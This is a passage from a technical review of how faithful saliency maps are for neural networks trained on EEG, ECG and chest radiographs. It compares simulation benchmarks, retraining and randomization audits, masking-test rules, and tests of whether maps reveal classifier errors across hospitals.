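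Most maps were worse with blurred noise than with white noise, and the share of colour on the shape fell most in the RIGID task. The suppressor argument predicts this, but $\alpha$ in the RIGID task was also lower for blurred noise (0.375) than for white noise (0.575), so some of the loss may come from the weaker signal.

Accuracy did not indicate which maps to trust either. In the RIGID task with blurred noise, the fully connected network classified 99.5% of test images correctly and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's maps were clearly better.

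### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to keep suppressors out of maps of non-linear models. The method first fits a linear model around the case at hand, as LIME does, which gives a weight $w_j$ for each part of the input. It then goes back to the training data, gives more weight to cases that resemble this one, and computes the linear model's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each of them. The score of part $j$ is its covariance with that output among the similar cases:

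$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}[x_j, \tilde{y}]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}[\tilde{y}] + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when there are few similar cases. The scores are the activation pattern from the linear theory, computed separately for each patient.

The XOR example with three electrodes shows why this can work. There, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, so the local output is

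$$\tilde{y} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + (w_1 - w_2 + w_3)\,d$$

At the patient's values, the local weights are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$, so the bracket is zero. The output contains no disturbance and the third electrode records only the disturbance, so the two should have no covariance.

Gjølbye and colleagues say this zero holds for a neighbourhood of any width, but their proof leaves out a side effect of selecting similar cases. Among cases with nearly the same reading at the first electrode, a larger disturbance goes with a smaller brain signal, so the two are no longer independent. Suppose all three sources have a variance of 1 and the patient's signals are 1 and −1. The gradient scores are then −1, 1 and 2. With a Gaussian neighbourhood that has a standard deviation of 1, PatternLocal still gives the third electrode as large a score as the other two. At a standard deviation of 3, the third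 score falls to a fifth of theirs, and at 10 it falls to 2%. The method therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood, which makes the map less specific to the patient.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal scored significantly better than all the other methods in the XOR and RIGID tasks, except that the edge detectors matched or beat it in the RIGID task with blurred noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also isolated the effect of noise type by holding the signal at $\alpha = 0.2$ in the XOR task while replacing the white noise with blurred noise step by step. Every other method got worse as the share of blurred noise grew, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. Because the signal strength did not change, this is the best evidence that correlated noise itself makes the maps worse.

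The tuning in these experiments favored PatternLocal. The researchers tuned each method's settings on images for which they knew the correct map, which a hospital would not have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient and several other methods had none.

The harder test used MRI slices from healthy adults aged 22 to 37, to which Oliveira and colleagues had added three to five artificial lesions. A convolutional network classified the lesions as round or irregular with more than 90% accuracy. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole segments of similar pixels, while the other methods scored single pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues report the share of the score that lies outside the lesions and the earth mover's distance, and lower values are better for both.

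| Method | Outside lesions, whole map | EMD, whole map | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 only | EMD, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 97% | 0.166 | 83% | 0.102 |
| LIME | 97% | 0.171 | 98% | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 0.101 | 54% | 0.166 |
| Gradient | 93% | 0.124 | 80% | 0.171 |
| Laplace filter | 96% | 0.131 | 100% | 0.185 |
| Sobel filter | 95% | 0.137 | 100% | 0.276 |

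Over the whole map, PatternLocal placed more of its score outside the lesions than any other method except LIME. Even the edge detectors did slightly better. When only the highest scores were counted, PatternLocal did much better than LIME and had the lowest EMD, but integrated gradients still placed a smaller share outside the lesions. (That 54% is an average of widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.) These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. Part of the problem is that a segment containing a small lesion also contains healthy tissue, all of which counts as false.

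PatternLocal also needs access to training data with enough cases similar to the patient's, and privacy rules may prevent that access. Each segment must correspond to the same structure in every image. If segment 12 covers part of the left frontal lobe in one patient and the edge of the skull in another, the covariance is meaningless. Standardised scans come closer to meeting this condition than everyday photographs do.

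### Artificial lesions on two backgrounds

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, varied the background but kept the lesions identical. Half the images had brain MRI slices as the background, and half had Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated texture, cut to the outline of a brain. One class had no lesions and the other had two round ones, each 10 pixels across. Networks classified 98% of the Perlin images and 94% of the MRI images correctly.

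How well the methods performed depended on the background. The plain gradient and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave clearer maps on MRI, while PatternNet did better on Perlin noise. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, mostly reproduced the background. A method that passes a test on one kind of image can therefore fail on another, even if the lesions are the same.

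Three methods, including the plain gradient, marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on MRI. For a patient this is the most worrying result in the study, but it comes from a few examples that Budding and colleagues inspected by eye. They computed scores only for images with lesions, because the scores compare lesion pixels with the rest of the image. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a healthy image would receive a convincing false lesion.

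Budding and colleagues also found that the usual ranking score, on which guessing gets 0.5, makes poor maps look good when lesions are small. The two simulated lesions cover about 157 of 26,880 pixels. A map that ranks every lesion pixel above 95% of the background and below the remaining 5% scores 0.95. But any threshold low enough to include the lesions also includes about 1,340 background pixels, so about 90% of the highlighted area is false.

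### Simulated EEG

*An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) is the largest EEG comparison of this kind discussed here. The researchers placed artificial sources in a computer model of the head, which calculates what scalp electrodes would record, and added noise from random sites in the brain and from the sensors. They trained separate networks to recognise the timing of a brief deflection, a change in a frequency band, or the location of a source, then tested twelve saliency methods at five noise levels. The noise had about twice the power of the signal at the lowest level (−3.5 dB) and about 200 times the power at the highest (−23 dB).

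Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74% for timing (chance is 25%), from 98% to 42% for frequency (chance is 25%) and from 99% to 72% for location (chance is 50%). DeepLift produced the most accurate maps of timing. It compares each network unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input and passes the differences back to the input. Grad-CAM was among the worst. The network halves its time resolution four times before its last convolutional layer, so one step of that layer covers about 64 milliseconds, and enlarging the map can't restore the lost detail. Grad-CAM failed in a similar way in the ECG check by Wagner and colleagues.

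Grad-CAM, however, was the most accurate method for location until the noise reached about −19 dB, after which it deteriorated much faster than the others. The researchers measured accuracy for location only by how well a map's overall distribution matched the true one. They could not count false highlights because volume conduction carries some signal to every electrode, so no electrode was strictly irrelevant.

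The plain gradient map also located the relevant frequencies and electrodes well, but it changed little when the researchers shuffled the labels before training or replaced the network's weights with random ones. Its accuracy must therefore come from something other than what the network learned, presumably the shape of the signal itself, as with the Laplace filter. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLift or layer-wise relevance propagation, which were accurate and also changed as they should in these tests. XAI-TRIS included both among its sixteen methods, and neither did notably better than the rest, so the recommendation may not hold for recordings with stronger suppressors.

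Some neural networks for EEG have gates that multiply each input by a learned number between 0 and 1, which serves as that input's importance score. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested such gates on simulated EEG with noise between 5 and 25 dB below the signal. The network estimated four properties of the simulated brain tissue from seven summary measures. The researchers compared each measure's gate score with the accuracy the network lost when they retrained it without that measure. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.61 for one type of gate and −0.56 for the other. Total signal power, by far the most useful measure, got the lowest or second-lowest score.

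The correlation was weaker, between −0.2 and −0.3, for the gate values alone, without the size of the input. One possible reason for the mismatch is that later layers can amplify whatever a gate has turned down, so a small gate value need not mean a small influence. The two types of gate did agree fairly well with each other, and both gave similar results across nine training runs. Agreement between maps or runs is therefore weak evidence that they are right. (The comparison concerns usefulness to the network, not false highlights.)

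### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulations use noise with the same statistical properties throughout. The blurred noise in XAI-TRIS is equally smooth in every image, so a network can learn one fixed way of cancelling it. In real recordings, a blink lasts a fraction of a second, muscle activity comes in bursts, and an electrode may come loose halfway through. These disturbances are neither stationary nor Gaussian. A network trained on such data might cancel a blink only while it lasts, making the saliency map misleading only during the blink, or it might not cancel the blink at all. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal acknowledge that their synthetic EEG lacks many of the artifacts in real recordings and that real EEG changes with context and learning.

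Experimenters can get closer to real noise by altering real recordings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines large pretrained EEG networks, replaces all channels over one region of the head with noise of plausible strength. Any highlight on those channels is then certainly false, but the experimenter still doesn't know which of the remaining channels carry the signal.

Real lesions have no exact outline, and for small lesions this can greatly change how much of a highlight counts as false. A round lesion 10 pixels across covers about 79 pixels. If a map marks a disc that is one pixel wider on every side, it covers 113, and 31% of the highlighted area counts as false. The extra ring is an error in a simulation, where the outline is known, but it could well be correct on a real scan, where the edge of a lesion fades into the surrounding tissue and two radiologists may draw it differently.

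The percentages also depend on signal strength, which researchers can set in a simulation but not in a hospital. Clark and colleagues chose a strength that would let their networks exceed 80% accuracy, and a different strength would have given different maps. So the 97% of PatternLocal's score that fell outside the artificial lesions is not an estimate of how much would fall outside real ones. The benchmarks also used much more training data, with 36,000 images per task for Clark and colleagues and 42,000 for Budding and colleagues, while Miwa and colleagues had 1,730 brain images in all. Chance patterns are much weaker in larger training sets, so the two benchmarks probably understate the false highlights that come from small clinical datasets.

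## Audits of models trained on ECG and EEG recordings

When a model is trained on real recordings, auditors can't add up the false highlighting on a saliency map as they can with an artificial lesion. They can still check whether the map has some of the properties a good map should have, and ECG and EEG researchers mostly use four such checks.

The simplest audit is to apply several saliency methods to the same network and recording and correlate the maps. A low correlation means that the highlights a reader sees depend on which method the software uses. It doesn't show that any of the maps is wrong, because the methods measure different things.

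An auditor can also keep the saliency method fixed and train a second copy of the network on the same data from different random starting weights. If the two copies' maps differ, they are a poor basis for conclusions about the disease, which has not changed. Each map may still correctly show what its own network relies on. Neighbouring chest leads of an ECG record much the same thing, so one copy could rely on lead V2 and the other on V3 and be equally accurate.

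*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the model-randomization test, which replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards. A network with random weights can't recognise any disease, so its map should not resemble the trained network's map. Some maps do, because they mostly trace the input. For example, a method might score each point by the absolute value of the weight times the signal, $|w_i x_i|$. If the weights and the signal values are normally distributed, the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of about 0.39, even though the two sets of weights are unrelated. The correlation is higher for an ECG, which is nearly flat for most of the beat and has one sharp spike. If the method keeps the signs, the correlation is zero.

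The masking test, discussed in the theory section, compares the harm to the model's performance from removing the highest-scored and the lowest-scored parts of the input, although some researchers remove only the highest-scored parts. The tester has to replace the removed signal with something, because a network built for eight leads can't accept seven, and the result depends heavily on the replacement.

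### Ninety networks trained on single heartbeats

*Signal or noise?* (2026), by Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues in Utrecht, applied all four checks to ECG networks, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. The networks received the median beat instead of the full ten-second recording. The recording software computes this single representative heartbeat by lining up all the beats, which suppresses much of the noise. The audit therefore shows how maps behave on cleaner signals than raw recordings.

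Arends and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in total. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. (AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random case with the diagnosis higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) They applied 12 saliency methods to 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients who were not in the training data, which produced more than 1.5 million maps.

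For some of these diagnoses, it is unclear what a correct map would look like. Sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia are a slow and a fast heart rate, which a single beat doesn't show directly. The networks must have used a correlate of heart rate, perhaps the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up. A map for tachycardia that marks the end of the T wave could therefore be faithful and still puzzle a cardiologist. Arends and colleagues point out that colour on a T wave is ambiguous because it may refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval.

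Agreement was high only between similar methods. Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input had a correlation of 0.96 with GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values in a similar way. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. Fine jitter could not explain this, because the researchers had smoothed the maps first.

The saliency maps of retrained copies agreed moderately. For most methods, the average correlation between the maps of two copies was between 0.41 and 0.65. It was lowest, at 0.29, for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. It was highest, at 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The overall average was 0.52, which doesn't quite fit with the averages of 0.54 to 0.62 for single diagnoses. Agreement was not much better for normal sinus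 rhythm, a simple diagnosis, which averaged 0.57.

Arends and colleagues think this conflicts with an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires networks that compute the same function to get the same map. I think the axiom doesn't apply, because it covers only networks that give the same output for every possible input, and two networks with an AUROC above 0.95 can differ on many inputs. There is still a practical problem, because a hospital that updates its software with a retrained copy may get a different map for the same patient, even though the software is just as accurate.

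Averaging over copies would reduce the problem. Suppose that each map consists of a pattern that all copies share and an independent deviation of its own. If single maps correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate sets of $k$ maps correlate at

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.52$ and ten copies in each set, this comes to 0.92. Averaging would not remove a false highlight that all the copies share, such as one that comes from a suppressor variable.

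The researchers ran the model-randomization test on only one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation. Within the first three steps of randomization, the AUROC and the correlation with the original maps fell sharply for all methods. The correlation ended near zero for most methods, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even when every layer was random.

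In the masking test, the researchers replaced the highest-scored data points, 1% at a time up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little random noise. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking, to about 0.65 with the ranking from the plain gradient, gradient times input or DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 with most of the others. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it fell only to 0.92.

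SmoothGrad's maps agreed best between copies and did best in the masking test, but failed the model-randomization test. Some of the agreement between copies may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for every copy. The masking result may also be too favourable, because gradient-based maps rank points by how strongly the network reacts to a small disturbance there. Adding noise at those points greatly harms the network's performance even if the original values had little to do with the diagnosis. Grad-CAM passed the model-randomization test but came last in the masking test.

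### Why ECG audits disagree about Grad-CAM

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, reached the opposite conclusion and recommended Grad-CAM. They trained networks to detect premature beats in single-lead strips of about eight seconds. The dataset had a label for every beat, so they could check whether a method highlighted the premature ones. They tested 11 methods, using only strips that the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

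Grad-CAM ranked first on all three scores. The first score is the overlap between the map's hottest points and the points in the premature beats, with equal numbers in each set, divided by their union. Grad-CAM reached 0.48, integrated gradients 0.22, the plain gradient 0.19 and a random map 0.11. The second score is the share of strips in which the hottest point lies on a premature beat. Grad-CAM reached 70%, integrated gradients 68% and a random map 19%. On the third, a masking score, Grad-CAM was barely ahead of integrated gradients (0.888 against 0.885).

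Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how finely a map has to resolve time. A method does well on these strips if it highlights the right beat, which lasts most of a second. In the Utrecht audit there was only one beat, and the map had to highlight the right part of it. Grad-CAM's time resolution was probably too coarse for this, as in the simulated EEG. The Utrecht network has 22 layers and halves its time resolution every two layers, and nine halvings reduce a beat of about 500 samples to a single sample.

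The wave-height check by Wagner and colleagues, which Grad-CAM may have failed for the same reason, makes use of the fact that an ECG repeats itself. They cut out the stretch from 300 milliseconds before each main spike to 500 milliseconds after it and averaged the maps of all the beats, so that a method could not look good because of one lucky beat. They also measured whether a map marks the right lead. If $\|a_i\|$ is the total size of the scores in lead $i$ and the network is measuring a wave in lead $l$, the measure is

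$$s_l = \frac{\|a_l\|}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} \|a_i\|}$$

A map that marks only the right lead gets 1, and one that spreads its scores evenly gets 1/12. But a low value doesn't always mean the map is wrong. Four of the twelve leads are arithmetic combinations of two others (lead III is lead II minus lead I), so a network could estimate a wave height in lead III from leads I and II, and a faithful map would then mark leads I and II.

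Wagner and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient map was the most sensible choice for ECGs. It is also one of the three methods that kept some correlation after randomization in Utrecht. In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) also trained networks to predict wave heights and intervals, and had experts judge the maps. According to Arends and colleagues' summary of the results, the maps varied substantially between methods and between tasks. A method that does well with wave heights therefore needs a new check before anyone uses it for diagnosis.

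The beat labels also give a rough idea of how much colour falls in the wrong place on real ECGs. An overlap score of 0.48 means that about a third of the points marked by Grad-CAM lay on normal beats, and the hottest point lay on a normal beat in 30% of the strips. This is the best of 11 methods on cases where the network was both confident and right. (Some of that colour is defensible, because a beat is only premature in relation to the one before it.)

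### EEG maps change with the network, the method and the recording

Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, compared two networks on EEG from 26 healthy volunteers who looked at three pictures. EEGNet is a small network designed for EEG, and ResNet is a larger one designed for images. Each network classified the EEG by which picture the person was looking at. EEGNet was right in 52% of cases and ResNet in 53%, compared with 33% for guessing.

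Although the accuracies were nearly the same, the maps marked different electrodes. For EEGNet, both the plain gradient and Grad-CAM marked the back of the head, over the visual cortex. For ResNet, the gradient map marked central electrodes, and Grad-CAM marked both the back and the front. All the maps placed the most important moments within the first 0.3 seconds after the picture appeared. These maps were averages over trials, people and training runs, and the researchers had removed blinks, muscle activity and heartbeats from the recordings, so maps of single raw recordings would probably vary more.

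Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with the size of the average EEG response and called this the interpretability score. Grad-CAM on the first layer scored highest, with 0.72 for EEGNet, while the gradient map scored 0.39. A high score is weak evidence that a map reflects the network, because a method that ignored the network and copied the EEG response would get a perfect score. The model-randomization test is designed to detect this fault. The researchers warn about the reverse case, in which a map with a low score marks something real that averaging has hidden.

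In a second experiment, 20 people heard tones, and the networks had to distinguish the half second before a tone from the half second after it. The gradient maps for the silent half second looked much like the maps for the half second with the tone, only a little fainter. The highlight in the silent maps needn't be false by the strict definition, because a network can recognise silence by the absence of the usual response about 0.1 seconds in, and the voltage at that moment differs between the two conditions. But a reader who took the highlight for a sign of brain activity would still be wrong, because it marks the absence of a response.

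Clinicians also need to know whether a patient would get the same map on another occasion. Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms*, had two resting recordings, made about an hour apart, from all but one participant. Their network separated 29 people with high scores on a depression questionnaire from 73 with low scores, with an AUROC of 0.82. They trained it on the first recordings only, then applied it unchanged to the second. The electrodes' importance rankings in the first and second recordings had a correlation of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.75).

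Since the network stayed the same, the difference must come from the recordings. Comparing recordings made an hour apart is also a mild test, because the laboratory and equipment were the same, and anything that lasts an hour, such as a poorly seated electrode or a tense jaw, would make the two maps more alike. The rankings from networks trained on different parts of the data had a correlation of 0.69. Any two of these networks share three quarters of their training data in five-fold cross-validation, so one would expect their maps to be fairly similar.

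Ramaiah and colleagues also ran a masking test. Removing the five highest-ranked electrodes lowered the predicted probability of high symptoms by 0.18 in people the network had correctly classified as having them, while removing five random electrodes lowered it by 0.06. But the top five (Fz, FCz, Cz, CPz and Pz) form a row along the middle of the head. Because of volume conduction, a network can use neighbouring electrodes to partly make up for the loss of five scattered ones, but this works less well when a whole row is missing. Other groups of five adjacent electrodes would have been a fairer comparison. Ramaiah and colleagues say the result doesn't establish these regions as markers of depression.

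### The masking test depends on the replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested the masking test itself. They ran it on images, sounds and EEG with three ways of replacing the masked parts:

- Zeros. An EEG electrode that reads exactly zero throughout is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the input is strange and not because it has lost information.
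- Interpolation. The tester fills in a missing electrode from its neighbours. This looks realistic, but the neighbours picked up some of the same signal, so part of the information stays in.
- Adversarial values. The tester computes a slightly altered copy of the recording in which every value has moved in the direction that harms the network most, and takes the replacements from this copy. Hsieh and colleagues propose this rule and call it Adversarial Information Masking (AIM).

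They then masked growing shares of the input up to 50%, once from the top of the map's ranking and once from the bottom. With $A_0$ for the accuracy on intact inputs, $A_{\text{all}}$ for the accuracy when everything is masked, and $A_k^{\text{top}}$ and $A_k^{\text{bottom}}$ for the accuracies at step $k$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A_k^{\text{bottom}} - A_k^{\text{top}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{all}}}$$

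Suppose accuracy is 80% on intact recordings and 50% on fully masked ones. If accuracy at some step is 56% when masking from the top of the ranking and 71% when masking from the bottom, that step contributes (71 − 56)/(80 − 50), or 0.5. A random ranking should score about 0.

Hsieh and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of input, three of them from EEG (electrodes, time windows and frequencies). For all six, the method ranked "most faithful" under the adversarial rule was different from the one ranked first under zeros or interpolation. Some of these differences are tiny, as with images, where one relative of Grad-CAM scored 0.538 under the adversarial rule and Grad-CAM scored 0.533. The differences for EEG electrodes are large.

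| Ranking of EEG electrodes | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.500 |
| Gradient, with signs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.148 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |

Integrated gradients is the best method with zeros but hardly better than chance with adversarial values. The 0.500 is an average over quite different datasets and networks, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Someone could therefore make integrated gradients look either faithful or useless by choosing the rule that gives that result.

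A linear model shows why this happens. Setting input $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is the score that integrated gradients gives with a zero baseline. Moving the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction lowers the output by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which is the absolute gradient times a constant. So each rule favors the saliency method whose scores are proportional to the drops in output that the rule causes. Deep networks aren't linear, but the pattern mostly holds in these results. When inputs were replaced with zeros, versions of integrated gradients scored best for sound waves, EEG electrodes and EEG time windows, and when they were replaced with adversarial values, unsigned versions of the gradient scored best for all three.

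Even in the two-electrode model from the theory section, the ranking of the electrodes depends on how their readings are changed. With the readings used there, setting the temple electrode to zero changes the output by 0.56, and setting the eye electrode to zero changes it by 0.89. With adversarial changes of size $\varepsilon$, the effects are $0.56\,\varepsilon$ for the temple electrode and $0.44\,\varepsilon$ for the eye electrode, so the temple electrode ranks first.

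Hsieh and colleagues argue that their rule is less biased, partly because random rankings score closer to zero with it. For EEG time windows, random rankings scored 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with their adversarial values. I'm not convinced by this argument. A random ranking reversed is another random ranking, so the average over enough of them should be zero whatever values replace the masked ones. A value of 0.126 suggests too few random rankings or some asymmetry in the procedure. Hsieh and colleagues also tested whether masking from the top and from the bottom ranked the saliency methods in the same order. Their rule was the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and input type, including 17 of the 27 that used EEG. They acknowledge that a consistent rule can still be biased, and they leave tests on data with a known answer to future work.

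The way each team replaced parts of the signal may also have added to the disagreement over Grad-CAM. Suh and colleagues replaced each 64-millisecond window with its average, which suits Grad-CAM because it marks broad stretches. The Utrecht researchers replaced single points 2 milliseconds apart and added noise.

### Highlights that pass the checks

Researchers offer these tests as proof that their maps are reliable. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) reports that 61% of the importance fell on the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat, and only 5% on the baseline between waves. Removing the top 20% of the input lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, while a random ranking lowered it by 12.4%, and the maps also changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. These results show that the maps depend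 on the network and mark parts of the input that affect its output, but not that those parts have to do with the arrhythmia. The QRS complex is also the tallest wave, and integrated gradients, one of the two methods in the study, multiplies the gradients by the signal's distance from the baseline, so tall waves tend to get high scores anyway.

An EEG study shows how a network can rely on the wrong signal without failing any of the four checks. In experiments on imagined movement, an arrow on a screen tells people whether to imagine moving their left or right hand, and a network has to identify the hand from the EEG. But the brain also responds to the arrow itself, and differently depending on which way it points. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple linear model could tell left from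 right cues with 88.75% accuracy when they appeared on one half of the screen, using only the EEG from around the moment of the cue.

Researchers trained networks on EEG recordings of 85 people from one dataset and 54 from another. One version of the input started when an arrow appeared, and the other, equally long, started half a second later. Both deep networks, a convolutional one and a large pretrained one, were significantly more accurate when the input included the arrow's onset. The saliency maps then mainly marked early activity over the parietal part of the head, behind the motor areas, which was most likely the response to the arrow. Without the onset, the rhythms of the motor areas became more prominent in the maps. An older method, which uses only the signal's average strength over the whole window and so can't pick out a brief response, was about equally accurate either way.

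The maps helped the researchers find the problem, but the four checks would probably have found nothing wrong with the maps. Retrained copies would have learned the response to the arrow again, randomizing the weights would have destroyed the map, and masking the early parietal signal would have lowered the accuracy. Different methods could also have agreed. The researchers recognized the artifact using knowledge from outside the network: when the arrow appeared and where the brain controls hand movement. Eilts and colleagues recall a similar case, in which a popular brain-computer interface that was supposed to work independently of gaze relied substantially on eye movements. Hospital staff do not record when a patient glances at something, so they would lack this kind of timing information.

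Retraining without the suspicious part, as Trocellier and colleagues did, would not identify a suppressor, because removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy. Another test is to train a network on the highlighted part alone. The half second after the arrow would probably be enough to tell left from right, while an electrode that records only blinks would do no better than guessing if blinks are unrelated to the disease. However, this test would also wrongly rule out the two informative electrodes in the XOR example.

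## Audits of models trained on medical images

A specialist can often outline the disease on a medical image, unlike on most ECG and EEG recordings. If a network flags fluid around the lung on a chest radiograph, an auditor can check whether the saliency map marks the fluid. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside a radiologist's outline. The probability that a random point falls inside the outline equals the fraction of the image the outline covers, so an enlarged heart is easier to hit by chance than a small nodule.

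A miss isn't always a false highlight. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so the tube is statistically related to the collapsed lung, and a network may well rely on it. A map that marks the tube misses the outline but isn't false by the strict definition. (It would still be of little use to a doctor, because the network would be recognising patients whom somebody has already diagnosed.)

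### Early benchmarks on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two large radiology datasets. They recommended locating abnormalities with a network trained for that purpose, on images where the abnormalities are outlined, rather than with a saliency map.

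Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on chest radiographs from Stanford. Three others drew their own outlines and marked the point they considered most representative. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best among seven saliency methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 43.2%). For lung lesions it was 65.9% worse. The maps were least accurate for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one image.

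Accurate classification didn't guarantee good maps. The network recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel lay on the device in only 36% of cases. These figures are favourable because the researchers scored only maps for findings that the network had detected, and because they averaged 30 networks. A single network had a worse hit rate for six of the ten findings.

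The hit rate also depends on only one pixel. Saporta and colleagues show a map that counts as a hit although the area shared by its highlighted region and the outline is only 8% of their combined area. When they scored the overlap instead, Grad-CAM was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists on average, but it beat them on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation. Researchers still use the outlines and the hit rate, for example to test multimodal language models in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025).

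### Right and wrong flags at three hospitals

These benchmarks concern patients who have the disease, so they don't cover false alarms, where there is no lesion for the map to highlight. False alarms are among the errors that a map is supposed to expose. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heat maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas they do or on irrelevant spots.

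Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps can reveal a classifier's mistakes. They trained two networks on 76,491 radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. These were DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. They then applied both networks to 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of a radiograph and a finding.

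That number overstates the evidence from new hospitals. The NIH radiographs account for 86% of the decisions, and in most decisions the network flagged nothing. The main test concerns flags, the findings a network declared present. DenseNet-121 raised only 480 flags at Stanford and 1,160 in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital.

On 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. Over all annotated findings, the hit rate for DenseNet-121 was 0.487 at NIH, 0.541 at Stanford and 0.327 in Hanoi. It also varied widely by type of finding. At NIH, the hottest pixel lay on the enlarged heart in 96% of cases, though a fixed point in the middle of the chest might do nearly as well. In Hanoi, the hottest pixel lay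 on pleural thickening in 5% of cases.

To score maps of false alarms too, the researchers needed a measure that doesn't require a lesion. They used what they call anatomical enrichment. If $R$ is the region of the chest, $\Omega$ the whole image and $L(u)$ the map's positive score at pixel $u$, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u)\,/\,\sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

$E$ is the share of the saliency map's colour that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the colour, $E$ is 1.6, which is also the median for DenseNet-121's flags at NIH. Evenly spread colour gives an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

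Enrichment measures only whether the colour lies on the part of the body where chest disease occurs. The region $R$ surrounds both lungs and the heart with some margin, so a map can get the highest possible score even if it marks the healthy left lung when the disease is in the right one.

Chapagai and colleagues compared enrichment with the margin, a simple measure of the network's confidence. The margin is the distance between the network's score and the threshold for raising a flag. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling right flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column shows the result of adding enrichment to an error detector that used the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for the image and a mirrored copy. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH patients and tested it on the other half and at the other hospitals.

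| Network and hospital | Flags (share wrong) | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 9,296 (64%) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 480 (47%) | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 1,160 (57%) | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 9,603 (65%) | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
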